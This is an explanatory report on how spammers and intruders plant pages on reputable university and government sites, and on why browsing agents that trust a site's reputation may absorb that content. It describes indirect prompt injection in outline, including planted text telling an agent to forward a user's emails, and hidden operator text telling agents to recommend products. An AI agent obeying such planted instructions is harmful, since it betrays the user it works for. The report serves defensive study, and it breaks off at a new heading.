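# Compromised Reputable Websites as a Route of Attack on Browsing Agents

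## Browsing agents, site reputation and how trusted sites are compromised

A browsing agent is an AI system that fetches web pages to answer a question or carry out a task. Some agents only search and read, while others also click, log in to accounts and pay for things. No agent can check everything it reads, so the surrounding software, and often the model itself, relies on the reputation of the site a page comes from. Both tend to give more weight to text at a government or university address than to the same text at an unknown one.

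Attackers exploit this by putting their own text on respected sites, a practice older than browsing agents. In 2015 spammers were planting adverts for prescription drugs, casinos and ready-written essays on university and government sites because search engines ranked those sites highly. A person who finds a casino advert on a state government's site will usually notice that something is wrong, but an agent may not. It may repeat a planted claim, meaning false information put on the page, such as an invented customer-service number. It may also fall for indirect prompt injection, which is text in outside content, such as a web page, written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions. For example, the text might tell the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The injection is called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the agent, which picks up the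 text while browsing.

### Domains, hosts and reputation signals

In the made-up address life.example.edu/visit, the domain is example.edu, the name the university registered. The host is the full name before the slash, life.example.edu, also called a subdomain of example.edu. The page is whatever the server returns for the complete address. A large university can have thousands of hosts, which may be on different machines run by different departments, contractors and half-forgotten projects. The university controls its list of names in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into machine addresses, but it does not necessarily control the machines those names lead to.

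A reputation signal is evidence about a whole domain or host. The simplest signal is the domain's ending. Anyone can buy a .com name, but some endings have a sponsor that restricts who may hold one. For example, only accredited post-secondary institutions may hold a .edu name. Liao, Yuan and colleagues, in *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble*, looked for planted advertising under 403 such endings from 141 countries. Other signals are a site's popularity rank, the number and quality of the links pointing to it, its age, and its absence from blocklists of malicious sites. A file that a stranger uploaded to a university's site this morning has the same .edu ending and long-established domain as the admissions page. A reputation-based filter admits, ranks or blocks pages by these signals and ignores their content, so it treats the two alike.

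Most of the people who plant such pages want search traffic. Search engine optimization (SEO) means making pages rank higher in search results, and much of it is legitimate. SEO spam is an illegitimate form in which outsiders plant pages or links on someone else's site to raise the ranking of a page or site. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a common form, a block of links in a page's code that ordinary visitors cannot see, most often leading to pornography or gambling. The links work because search engines count a link from a respected site in its target's favour.

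### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent which vaccinations a trip to Kenya requires and where in Portland to get them. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the search process for one widely used family of models. The model decides from the prompt whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, receives a list of results and may search again. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. Reputation can influence the search as early as the query, if the model adds the name of a health agency it knows.

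The search engine then ranks the candidates, deliberately taking site reputation into account. According to Google's spam policies, the company generally presumes that a page, even a new one, is of similar quality to the other pages on its domain. A page added to a health agency's site an hour ago therefore starts with the reputation the agency earned through its own advice.

A developer can narrow the results with a list of allowed or blocked domains. These lists are coarse. In Anthropic's tool, an entry for a domain also covers all its subdomains, and *WebSearchFilters*, a reference page for the LangChain programming library, gives the same rule for OpenAI's web search. A hospital that allows example.edu for the medical school's pages also allows a forgotten test server under the same domain. Anthropic's tool also accepts narrower entries that include a path, such as example.com/blog.

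Next the agent chooses which results to use, each of which comes with a title and an address. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write a short program that filters the results before it reads them, and that program can select by domain. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran 12 models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They paired items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. The preference was strong enough to outweigh quality. When one item met one requirement fewer than its rival and the agent picked only one of them, the median rate of picking the worse item was 68% if it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, and 2% if the sites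 were reversed.

The favoured sites might have had better items in ways the matching missed, so the researchers also swapped the site labels on pairs of items without changing the titles or text. The same content did better under the favoured label in every model and every field, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, though the smallest differences (all for hotels) could be chance. In another test, they hid all signs of the source and then restored them step by step. For nine of the eleven models in that comparison, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. Song and colleagues also noticed agents using a site's reputation to infer missing details. For example, when a listing gave no price, an agent would reason that the retailer was usually cheap. An agent could similarly rely on a university's reputation when it finds an unsupported claim at the university's web address.

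The results show that a site's address strongly influences agents, but these were ordinary shops, booking sites and publishers with genuine content, so the results do not show that an agent would believe a casino page on a government site. The researchers defined a source as the registered domain, which groups together every host under it. That was reasonable for shops, but an intruder on a neglected host depends on the same grouping.

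Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts that were identical in meaning but attributed to different sources. They asked the models which text was better, for instance which news story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which mostly agreed from model to model, and instructions to disregard the source had little effect. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was the label on a health paper, but only 19% of the time when it was the label on a computer vision paper. Models may therefore trust a planted page less when its subject clearly does not match the site, but an attacker who writes about medicine on a hospital's site would avoid this problem.

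If the search results are not enough, the agent fetches the whole page. Anthropic's fetch tool returns the full content of web pages and PDF files, but only from addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. Anthropic set this restriction to make it harder for anyone to send private data out in a made-up address, and it advises against using the tool where the agent handles both untrusted text and sensitive data. The restriction does not stop the agent from fetching a page with injected instructions if the search engine listed that page. Some companies configure the Claude desktop application with a network allowlist that also limits which sites the agent can fetch from, so a site's reputation can matter a second time, when someone decides whether to put it on the list.

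After a page is fetched, a program extracts its text for the model and may discard the colours, sizes and positions that a browser would apply before showing the page to a person. Google's policies list the usual ways of hiding text from people, including white letters on a white background, a font size of zero and text positioned off the screen. An extractor that ignores styling passes this hidden text to the model with the rest of the page. It may also combine the article, the comments beneath it and a rented advertising block under one address, in which case all three benefit from the domain's reputation.

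Finally, the model writes its answer or acts. Claude's answers cite each source's address and title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, so the user also sees a respectable name beside the claim and may check no further. If the agent is also booking the appointment, a false clinic address or a planted instruction can lead it to make a payment or submit personal details before the user has read anything.

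### How outsiders get text onto a reputable site

An injected page is a page, file or passage that an outsider put on a site without the operator's consent. Injection methods differ in how much of the site they let the outsider control.

Liao and colleagues found that direct intrusion accounted for about 80% of the compromised sites in their study. They also recovered xise, a kit used by gambling spammers. It searched Google for high-profile sites and scanned them for weak components, such as the database manager phpMyAdmin and several text-editing add-ons. It then obtained a shell, which lets the intruder run commands on the server, and generated pages based on the keywords and target site its user entered. It stored these pages deep in folders where an administrator would rarely look, and left scripts that kept producing more for search engines to index. One campaign that used the kit reached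 872 domains with restricted endings and 3,426 ordinary ones. The software is old now, but intruders continued to use this route. Times Higher Education reported that essay-writing services had planted pages on university sites from 2018, and more heavily from 2020, apparently through website vulnerabilities. Some intruders use the same access to deface a site, replacing its pages with their own message.

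An attacker with a stolen password does not need a weak component. Anyone with an editor's login can publish through the site's normal screens, and the resulting page has the site's own design. *Client-Side Attack Recap* (2025), from the security company cside, describes a campaign on more than 5,000 sites running WordPress, a common program for building websites, in which a malicious script created an administrator account and sent existing credentials to the attackers. The recap documents the theft but does not report which pages, if any, the attackers then published with those logins, so there is less evidence for this route than for the others.

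**Open uploads.** Many public bodies let visitors attach files to a form, and some servers then publish those files at a public address. The search-marketing blog il.ly found spam PDFs and pages on hosts belonging to Duke University, the states of Michigan and California, and Wayne State University. The Duke host held over 1,200 PDFs, and one file on a Michigan environmental site ranked first in Google for a search about software that undresses people in photographs. The blog lists outdated publishing software, vulnerable plugins and badly configured upload forms as possible causes, but does not establish which applied to each site. Its traffic figures, such as 21.8 million visits for the Duke host, are estimates. The files themselves are much easier to verify, since a search restricted to the host brought them up.

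**Comments and forums.** An outsider needs only a text box and lax moderation to post spam here. Google calls these posts user-generated spam and notes that site owners often do not know about them. In Liao and colleagues' data, blog and forum spam made up part of the remaining 20%, alongside links that exploit exposed scripts on a site to generate advertising pages on demand. Spammers can also make a site's search page display their text by searching for it and getting the resulting address indexed.

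**Taking over an abandoned subdomain.** The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lost control of a host in this way without anyone breaking into its machines. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, reconstructed the steps for the security company Infoblox:

1. The CDC had a test application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and a DNS record that made ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov an alias for it.
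2. The agency gave up the Azure service but left the record in place. Such an alias, pointing to something that no longer exists, is a dangling record.
3. The attacker opened an Azure account and created a site with the same name as the missing one.
4. From then on, anyone who asked for the CDC host reached the attacker's server.

In February 2025 hundreds of addresses appeared on that host, some advertising pornographic videos, and search results listed them under the CDC's name. Portal and Burton attribute the takeover to an actor they call Hazy Hawk, active since at least December 2023, whose other victims include health.gov.au, alabama.gov, the University of California, Berkeley and University College London. The last step costs almost nothing, but finding a usable record is harder because cloud providers respond differently when a resource is missing, and some, including Azure, have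 protections against reuse of old names. In June 2026 *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) described a large campaign of the same type against subdomains of Berkeley, Columbia University and Washington University in St. Louis.

The case that links this kind of spam most directly to AI answers also involved neglected hosts. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* that one spam operation had filled hosts under vaccines.gov, NPR, Stanford, the American Council on Education and the chipmaker Nvidia with AI-generated articles. Nvidia's host, an apparently abandoned events site, held more than 62,000 of them. NPR's seems to have been left over from a 2014 listeners' project. The articles covered subjects from pornography to eyelash salons and simple mathematics problems, and all were credited to "Ashley", with the same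 photograph on every site. Readers who clicked through from a search engine ended up on a marketing site called WowLazy. 404 Media did not establish how the operation got in. Dormant hosts on several unrelated domains would be consistent with either dangling DNS records or unpatched software.

The discovery began when someone searched for the best cat cafes in Portland and found an Nvidia address among the top results. 404 Media then searched for "Thumpers Cat Cafe", which does not exist. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the ordinary results, described it as a popular destination for cat lovers. The claim came from a page on a University of California, Riverside host that was no longer available. Nvidia's host went offline within two hours of the reporter's enquiry.

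**Altered scripts and plugins.** Modern web pages load code from other companies for statistics, advertising or maps, and each supplier can change what the page contains. In January 2025 cside found a campaign that used this to hide links on government and university sites. Cyber Security News' *New JavaScript Attack Hijacking Government And University Websites* explains that the page loaded a script from scriptapi.dev, which inserted links just before its own position in the page and used styling to hide them from visitors. Search engines could still count the links in favour of the sites they led to. The attack worked on sites built with quite different software, from WordPress to Microsoft's ASP.NET.

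The size of the campaign is uncertain. cside's first announcement put it at more than 500 sites, and its recap for the quarter at about 1,000. Another cside summary returns to about 500 and dates the discovery to April. These figures support only "at least 500". The company also gives different explanations of how the script got onto the pages, citing outdated bundles of code in the recap and a fake script source or a hijacked statistics plugin in the other summary. For browsing agents, the number of sites matters less than the fact that the links appeared only when the script ran. An agent that works through a real browser would have them in its page, but an agent that only downloads the page's code would not. The links were meant for search engines, but a script with that much access could also have added a paragraph written for an AI system.

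Plugins run on the server, so their output can reach both kinds of agent. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* traced one case from backups. A buyer paid a six-figure sum for a business with more than 30 WordPress plugins and in August 2025 released an update whose notes mentioned only a compatibility check. The update added 191 lines, including a way for the new owner to run code on every site with the plugin. The backdoor stayed inactive for eight months, until the owner switched it on over 5 and 6 April 2026. Infected sites then began to serve spam links and fake pages, but only to Google's crawler (a trick known as cloaking). WordPress.org closed 31 plugins the next day and then forced an update that disabled the backdoor, but it left the code already in each site's configuration file, which kept serving spam. The security company Wordfence (2026)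 recorded the same sale and backdoor, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Akamai reported a similar purchase of a popular polyfill project, code that many sites embed to help older browsers. The new owner used it to send some mobile visitors to scam sites.

An operator whose site is compromised this way may have made no mistake beyond trusting a supplier. The backdoor arrived in a software update, and installing updates is standard advice for preventing break-ins.

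### What counts as an injected page

A case meets the definition if an outsider is responsible for text on the site and the operator did not consent to it. Most of the cases above clearly meet this definition, but others require an argument. How they are classified matters because a count of injected pages means little unless it is clear what was counted.

Text that a site's own operator wrote for AI systems does not count as a compromise. For example, a shop may add a line to its pages, perhaps invisible to humans, telling agents to recommend its products. An agent may be wrong to obey it, but no outsider is involved, and the site's reputation still belongs to the party that wrote the text.

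Readers' comments are harder to classify. The operator built the comment box for people to use, so an ordinary comment is there with consent, and Google likewise treats forums and comment sections as a normal part of a site. But the operator has not consented to everything posted there. A block of casino links under an article on tax law, or a comment written only to give orders to passing AI systems, is outside what the operator invited and counts as injected. So does an advert uploaded through a form for permit applications. Liao and colleagues drew a similar line when they included blog and forum spam under "compromise". An ordinary comment does not count as injected, but it can still be false, and the operator's reputation is not evidence either way.

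A section rented to an advertiser can mislead an agent as badly as a hacked page, though it isn't a compromise because the operator agreed to it. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "site reputation abuse", which covers outside material that a site publishes mainly to exploit its established ranking. The policy's current examples include an educational site with a third party's sponsored reviews of payday loans and a medical site with a page on the best casinos. Google's reviewers consider, among other things, whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A spam page planted by hackers would also do badly on all of these, so an observer who can't see the contract may be unable to tell the two apart. The remedies differ because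 only the operator of the hacked site wants the page removed.

An expired domain that a stranger buys does not count as a compromised site either. If a charity lets its domain lapse and a pill seller registers it, the seller becomes the site's operator, so the pages it adds are not injected. The domain's reputation survives because old links still point to it and its recorded age may still look impressive. Google treats this as a separate kind of abuse and gives examples such as casino content on a former elementary school's site.

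An abandoned subdomain looks similar, but a page that an outsider puts there counts as injected, because the CDC still holds cdc.gov. Portal and Burton recount an incident in which a host under msn.com was an alias for msnmarthastewartsweeps.com, a promotional name that was no longer registered. A spammer bought the name and used it to send email as MSN. If the spammer had put up a web page instead, visitors to either address would have found the same page, but it would have been the new owner's own page at the promotional name and an injected page at the msn.com address.

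A look-alike domain, such as a misspelling of a bank's name, is not a compromised reputable site, because the attacker has put nothing on the bank's own site. Google classifies it under scams and impersonation. The look-alike does not inherit the real bank's reputation signals, and an exact match against a list of allowed domains will reject it, but a model that judges addresses by appearance may accept it. Khan and colleagues found that models treat a source's web address much like its brand name when the two look alike, and warn that impersonators could exploit this. Models can also fail to recognise a genuine source when its identifier looks less like its name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck.

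## How often reputable sites carry injected pages

The main studies looked for planted pages where they expected to find them, by searching for spammers' vocabulary, going through complaints to Google or reading archives where intruders post evidence of their break-ins. None took a random sample of pages from reputable sites and counted how many an outsider had planted. Some studies counted domains, while others counted hosts or single addresses. All the counts concern advertising and vandalism, and none of the studies looked for text written for AI systems.

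### The 2015 survey of restricted endings

The broadest survey of university and government sites is more than a decade old. Between August and October 2015, Liao and colleagues searched Google and Bing for terms such as "casino" and "cheap essay" on sites under 403 restricted domain endings. The searches returned about 100,000 hosts, and the researchers flagged a host when the pages matching a term shared little vocabulary with the rest of the site. They identified 11,473 infected hosts under 9,734 domains, with about a million injected URLs in total. They estimated, from partly manual checks, that 1.5% of the flags were wrong and that the method caught about 90% of the infections among the hosts it examined.

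The researchers found injected pages on 246 of an estimated 8,955 .edu domains and 175 of an estimated 6,251 .gov domains, just under 3% of each. Both totals come from records of which names computers looked up between January 2014 and August 2015. The paper calls them both hosts and domains, but they are almost certainly domains, because .edu has far more than 8,955 hosts. The true rate was probably above 3%, because the researchers inspected only the top 100 results for each query and would have missed a domain whose injected pages ranked lower or advertised something outside their 597 search terms.

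The paper gives two infection rates for Chinese government sites. Its introduction gives about 2% of 62,667 gov.cn domains, while a later passage gives 12% and calls gov.cn the least protected domain ending. The study counted 1,240 infected gov.cn domains, which matches the 2% rate. The 12% appears to be gov.cn's share of all infected domains in the study (1,240 of 9,734, or 12.7%), and the figures beside it for other endings fit the same reading. Chinese government sites therefore made up about an eighth of the infected domains, but an individual one was no more likely to have injected pages than an American one. Among the ten endings with the most infected domains, edu.cn, used by Chinese universities, had the highest rate, at 6% (238 of 3,912).

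About 75% of the infections were on sites among the million most visited in the Alexa popularity ranking, including the US National Institutes of Health (196th), the state of California (649th) and MIT (789th). This share is partly a result of the method, because a search for spam finds it first on sites that rank well. A comparison within the three largest campaigns is more informative, because the same spammers infected sites under restricted domain endings and under general ones such as .com. In those campaigns, 50% to 75% of the infected sites under restricted endings were in the top million, compared with 10% to 30% of those under general endings.

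The researchers rechecked 20,000 injected pages every two days until November 2015 to measure how long infections lasted. Most lasted 10 to 20 days, some lasted more than a month, and one on California's domain lasted at least 60 days. In the three large campaigns, site operators cleaned up only 12% of the sites under restricted domain endings within ten days, compared with over 25% of the others. The infections lasted longer than these figures show, because the researchers counted from when they found a page rather than when the spammer planted it.

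### Takedown requests as a record of compromise

Copyright complaints from pornographic performers provide evidence for more recent years. Spammers use the names of performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, to attract searchers. The performers own their material, so they can ask Google to remove infringing addresses from its results under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. Google publishes records of these requests, and in 2026 the security company UpGuard selected those that concerned adult content and named a government or education domain. Such a request is probably a sign of a compromised site, since a university is unlikely to publish pirated pornography on purpose.

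From September 2011 to May 2026, the requests named 1,799 such domains in 77 countries, 1,303 of them in education and 496 in government. (The figure of 2,167 domains in press reports comes from an earlier version of the analysis.) The number named each year rose from 80 in 2020 to 675 in 2025.

The effort to find these pages grew much more than eightfold, so compromise did not necessarily become eight times as common. The number of copyright owners who had filed requests against government and education domains rose from 336 at the end of 2020 to 9,742 at the end of 2025, and the yearly number of requests rose from 374 to about 220,000. Each performer's name is another search term, and specialist companies now run the searches automatically. A university that was hosting spam in 2020 would be missing from that year's count if nobody had searched for the right name. UpGuard thinks that compromise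 has grown but that its visibility has grown much faster, and the data don't show how much of the rise is due to each. More searching doesn't always find more domains. In 2024 the cumulative number of owners tripled, but the number of domains named that year fell from 394 to 372.

A single careless filer can also distort the record. In 2017 the company that runs the webcam site Chaturbate sent a burst of 1,477 requests, many of them specious. Those requests included 577 of the 609 government and education domains named that year. UpGuard leaves the burst out of its figures.

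A takedown request is an allegation about an address, usually sent by a company paid to find infringements, and the sender doesn't have to examine the server first. Google removed 132,266 of the 629,583 reported addresses, about 21%, and took no action on 466,797. The remaining sites may still have been tampered with, because Google was only judging copyright complaints. Even a correct complaint doesn't prove a break-in, since some of the techniques UpGuard describes don't need one. For example, a spammer can abuse an open redirect, a link on a respected site that forwards visitors to any address added to it.

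### Advertising through a site's own search page

Another technique that needs no break-in produced the largest count of addresses. *Into the Dark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this technique with Baidu, China's leading search engine. When a visitor searches a site for something it doesn't have, some sites return a "no results" page that repeats the visitor's words in its title and address. A spammer can search a university's site for "Macao Sun City Online Website" followed by the address of a gambling site, and the university's server produces a page with that advert as its title.

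The spammer then posts links to that page on other sites that search crawlers visit. Once a search engine indexes the page, the advert appears in its results under the university's name. The spammer includes the name of Sun City, a well-known gambling venue in Macao, so that people searching for the venue will come across the advertised site.

The result counts as an injected page even though no one has stored a file on the university's server. Every new phrase makes another such page, so their number has no natural limit.

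Zhang and colleagues examined web pages that Baidu stored on 125 days between 1 May and 19 September 2023, about 60 million pages a day. They found links to 3,222,864 of these addresses on 10,209 abused sites. About 77% advertised adult content and 20% gambling. In a manual check of 1,400 addresses, the false positive and false negative rates were each about 2%. The addresses were spread very unevenly, with 154,969 on the UN refugee agency's website alone. Attackers used 909 of the sites for more than 30 days. Zhang and colleagues counted 228 education sites and 162 government sites among the victims. A commercial service that sorts sites by subject identified 540 and 307, perhaps because it also recognises schools and agencies without a .edu or .gov ending.

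The researchers also tested which sites a spammer could use in this way. They entered a harmless phrase in the search boxes of education and government sites around the world, and counted a site as vulnerable if the phrase appeared in both the address and the title of the resulting page. Of the domains they could test, 5,230 of 21,273 education domains (24.6%) and 3,245 of 23,008 government domains (14.1%) were vulnerable. Government sites did better partly because many show the same title for every search. These percentages are rates of vulnerability, and actual abuse was far rarer in Baidu's data.

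Baidu's logs recorded about 6 million views of the abused addresses in four days, but one person can view many pages, so the number of people who saw the spam is unknown. Baidu now runs the researchers' detector every day, and Bing told the researchers it had put in a fix, so the technique may work less well today.

The team's lists of 22,641 education and 24,947 government domains also provide a rough denominator for UpGuard's count. The 492 education domains named in takedown requests in 2025 would be about 2% of the first list, and the 183 government domains about 0.7% of the second. Because the two projects collected domains differently, these percentages indicate only the order of magnitude, which for education is the same as in 2015.

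### Gambling campaigns in Brazil and Indonesia

*Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* (2025), from the security company Hunt.io, describes an exposed server that the company's analysts found in June 2025. The server was running a spam campaign on hijacked hosts under gov.br, the Brazilian government's domain. It held a copy of a genuine government page as a template, a database of keywords and a stock of news articles. When a search crawler requested a page, a program inserted a keyword into the template, added six paragraphs assembled from the articles, and put in links to more pages of the same kind. According to the report, the campaign redirected human visitors to betting sites and other dubious destinations.

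The scripts had generated more than 630,000 addresses. The report does not state how many hosts were behind them or how many of the addresses a search engine ever listed. One of its image captions gives the figure as "630K gov.br Subdomains", which would mean 630,000 hijacked hosts. But the program made each address by combining a hijacked host with a category and a keyword, so a few dozen hosts and a long list of keywords would be enough to reach that total.

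Steding-Jessen and Hoepers (2025), of Brazil's national incident response team, explain how such campaigns stay hidden in *Fighting Malicious SEO Campaigns at a National Level*. Intruders add a module to the web server's software. When a search crawler requests a page, or a person arrives from a search result, the module fetches advertising from the attacker's machine and serves it. The site's own files never change, and anyone who types in the address sees the normal site or a "page not found" message, so a survey that visited these sites directly would find nothing wrong. Few administrators respond to the team's warnings. Several of those who did removed the module without finding out how the intruder had got in, and had the same problem again two or three days later.

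Intruders also return to sites in Indonesia, where gambling is illegal. Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025), in *Just Dork and Crawl*, used a service that searches Google every two hours for nine words common in gambling adverts, such as "slot" and "gacor", on sites under the country's .id ending. The service returned 453 pages between 27 May and 25 June 2025. The researchers confirmed gambling content on 346 of them, spread over 147 sites, of which 65 were academic sites and 39 were government sites. Of the 92 false alarms, 60 came from the search term "bet", which also matched words like "between" and "beta".

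The median time until the gambling words first disappeared from a page was 32.7 hours, far shorter than the 10 to 20 days in Liao and colleagues' data. But this study checked every hour for any interruption, while Liao and colleagues checked every two days whether the page was still there. The researchers also counted a page as fixed if their crawler could not reach it, so some of the quick repairs may have been servers going down for a few hours. Of the 346 pages, 150 lost the words and later had them again, and one went through 112 such cycles. An agent is exposed whenever the page it fetches contains the planted text, and a site that has been cleaned once may contain it again a week later.

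### Defacement archives

Zagi and colleagues use the term defacement for pages that contained SEO spam, and they saw no "hacked by" messages. About half of the pages used a styling instruction that hides text from human readers, whereas defacers want people to see what they have done. Many defacers add a team name and greetings to friends, then submit the page to a public archive that keeps a copy as proof.

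Maggi, Balduzzi and colleagues analysed 12,992,166 reports made to five of these archives between January 1998 and September 2016 in *Web Defacement Campaigns Uncovered*. Over 12 million of the reports came from one archive, Zone-H. They also published the work as a conference paper, *Investigating Web Defacement Campaigns at Large* (2018). Balduzzi, Flores and colleagues used the same collection in *A Deep Dive into Defacement* and counted 9,929,484 different domains and 104,135 defacers.

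University and government sites account for a small share of defacements. The .edu ending was among the five most often defaced in 1998, 2000 and 2001, and .gov was among them in 1999, but neither made the top five in any later year up to 2016. The .com ending came first every year. Many defacers use automated tools to scan large numbers of sites for a known weakness, then deface whichever sites have it.

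Defacers also tell the archives how they got in. The most common answer, with 2.4 million reports, was a flaw that let them load their own file into the site's program. Attacks on an administrator or user, such as stealing a password, appeared in 1.1 million reports. If even a fraction of those 1.1 million are true, stolen passwords are a more common way in than the published investigations of spam suggest. But no one can verify the answers, and Maggi and colleagues rate them as having low trustworthiness. They also distrust the motives that defacers select from the archives' menus, and relied on the defaced pages instead.

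Many of those pages are political. Maggi and colleagues found clusters of them after the September 11 attacks, the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the death of Osama bin Laden. These campaigns attract more attention than their size would suggest. The main wave of #OpIsrael, a campaign that recurs every April, produced about 11,000 defacements, less than 0.1% of the collection.

More recent studies of wartime defacement have found similar results. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, collected defacement reports from five archives for the first half of 2022. After merging duplicates, they had 317,049 reports. They accepted 274,963 as valid and could not confirm the other 13%. Ten defacers were responsible for 30% of the valid reports. In one case, an intruder broke into a single server and claimed all 760 websites on it, so even the number of valid reports can greatly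 exceed the number of break-ins.

Researchers read the messages on 5,899 defaced Russian and Ukrainian sites. About 46% were posted for amusement or reputation, and another 21% were self-expression, such as a favourite motto. Fewer than 7% took a side in the war, and 1.5% had a financial motive. Attacks on both countries rose after the invasion and returned to normal within a few weeks.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025), in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, repeated the study for the war in Gaza, with 105,432 defacements worldwide between August 2023 and January 2024. Of the 1,816 against Israeli and Palestinian sites, 76% hit businesses under .co.il and only 16 (0.9%) hit educational websites. Politics mattered more this time, with 31% of the messages supporting the Palestinians. The researchers still saw little evidence of successful attacks on prominent targets, though the exceptions included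 an Israeli military host and 16 hosts of Israel's largest public college.

Spam and defacement counts are wrong in different ways. Defacers advertise their work, so the archives are full of trivial sites and contain some false claims. Spammers need search engines to find their pages but benefit when the site's operator doesn't notice them, so researchers find only the spam they know how to search for. Spam is the greater concern for browsing agents because it is designed to rank for questions someone might ask. Defacers have no particular reason to make their pages rank, and the defacement is usually obvious to anyone who visits.

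### From the share of domains to the share of pages

Because a browsing agent reads individual pages, the relevant base rate is the share of pages of a given kind that are injected. The share of .edu domains that are infected, about 3%, is a poor guide to this rate, because a domain counts as infected whether it has one injected page or a thousand, and however many genuine pages it also has.

Liao and colleagues found 29,580 injected addresses on 250 hosts under the 246 infected .edu domains, or about 120 injected pages per domain. Nearly every infected university had only one infected host. The study did not count genuine pages, but if the average .edu domain had, for illustration, 10,000 pages, the 8,955 domains would have had about 90 million in total. About 0.03% of those would have been injected, so an agent that picked a .edu page at random would have had a one in 3,000 chance of landing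 on an injected one. The chance would be smaller if the sites were larger.

Agents find pages by searching rather than picking them at random, so the share of injected pages among their results depends on the query. To continue the example, suppose that one in ten injected pages mentions an online casino and that one in 50,000 genuine university pages does. A search for online casinos under .edu would match about 3,000 injected pages and 1,800 genuine ones. Over 60% of the matching pages would be injected, about 1,900 times the rate for .edu pages in general, although the sites and their reputations are the same.

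The real data show the same effect on a smaller scale because they count domains. The table compares the infected share of all domains under an ending with that of the domains Liao and colleagues monitored, which they found by searching for spam terms.

| Ending | Infected domains | Estimated total | Share of total | Monitored after spam searches | Share of monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .edu | 246 | 8,955 | 2.7% | 2,502 | 9.8% |
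| .gov | 175 | 6,251 | 2.8% | 1,562 | 11.2% |
| edu.cn | 238 | 3,912 | 6.1% | 1,173 | 20.3% |
| gov.cn | 1,240 | 62,667 | 2.0% | 2,904 | 42.7% |

Most of the .edu and .gov domains that came up in searches for spam terms had no injected pages. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, for example, came up for "casino" because it teaches casino management. More specific queries return a higher proportion of spam. Liao and colleagues also searched general domains, such as .com, for 1,000 longer phrases like "payday loan no credit check". They flagged 7,430 of the 23,098 hosts that came up, or 32%, although about 9% of those flags were mistakes. In the Indonesian study, which searched for gambling slang, 76% of the pages returned were confirmed spam.

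Abused search pages can rank highly in search results. Zhang and colleagues took 50 attractive phrases from the spammers' keywords and entered them in Google and Bing. Abused search pages appeared on the first page of results for 27 of the phrases on Google and 9 on Bing. For five phrases, every result on Google's first page was spam, so an agent that read only the top few results would have had nothing genuine to compare them with.

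Users can come across injected pages without asking about gambling, because spammers attach their adverts to whatever people search for. Searching Google for "Anguilla Facebook bidding", for example, brought up spam, and the spam articles on Nvidia's abandoned host were discovered through a search for cat cafes. None of these studies measured how often injected pages turn up for ordinary questions, which are most of what people ask a browsing agent.

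## Why reputation-based filters let injected pages through

People who build search engines, office firewalls and browsing agents have sensible reasons for judging a page by its site. The web has far more pages than anyone can inspect, and looking up a domain in a list takes almost no time. The argument for reputation-based filters has four premises:

- Good sites mostly host good pages.
- A page resembles the other pages on its site.
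- A site's reputation falls soon after the site goes bad.
- Blocking a site costs little, even when the decision is wrong.

Reputation-based filtering works well against a domain that a criminal registered last week to imitate a bank. The criminal controls every page on it, it has no established good reputation, and blocking it doesn't inconvenience legitimate users.

Reputation-based filtering works badly when an outsider plants a page on someone else's site, because the site's reputation was earned by someone other than the page's author. Reputable sites still host mostly good pages. On the rough figures in the previous section, only about 0.03% of .edu pages were injected, but that average is little help to an agent whose search matches a spammer's keywords. Google's spam policies warn that a site's existing pages might show no signs of hacking after an intruder adds new ones, so checking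 the old pages doesn't show whether the new ones are safe. The site's reputation falls only if somebody notices the injected pages, and intruders work hard to hide them. Some compromised sites are also too useful to block.

### How an injected page inherits a site's score

Suppose a filter scores each domain by the share of its pages that are genuine, and admits every page on a domain that scores at least 95%. A university has a million genuine pages, and an intruder adds one that advertises a casino. Even if the filter's operator finds the casino page and counts it, the university's score only falls from 100% to 99.9999%. The filter still admits the casino page because the score depends almost entirely on the university's other pages.

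The intruder could add more than 52,000 casino pages before the university's share of genuine pages fell below 95%. A village clinic with 18 genuine pages would fall below 95% after one injected page (18 out of 19 is 94.7%), and the filter would then reject the clinic's genuine pages too. Real search engines combine many signals and keep their formulas secret, but any score for a whole domain has the same weakness, because one injected page on a large site hardly changes the score and still benefits from it.

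A study of illegal online pharmacies suggests how much spammers gain from inheriting a hacked site's reputation. For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day for most of the period from April 2010 to February 2011. They found over 7,000 hacked sites that redirected visitors to pharmacies. Only 6% of these had .edu addresses, while 55% were under .com. To measure exposure, they added up each site's daily appearances in the results, halving the weight for every ten places further down. The .edu sites accounted for 35% of the total and the .com sites for 30%, so the average hacked .edu site provided about eleven times as much exposure as the average hacked .com site. Some of this difference arose because the .edu sites stayed in the results longer, and each extra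 day added to their total.

### Trust that passes through links

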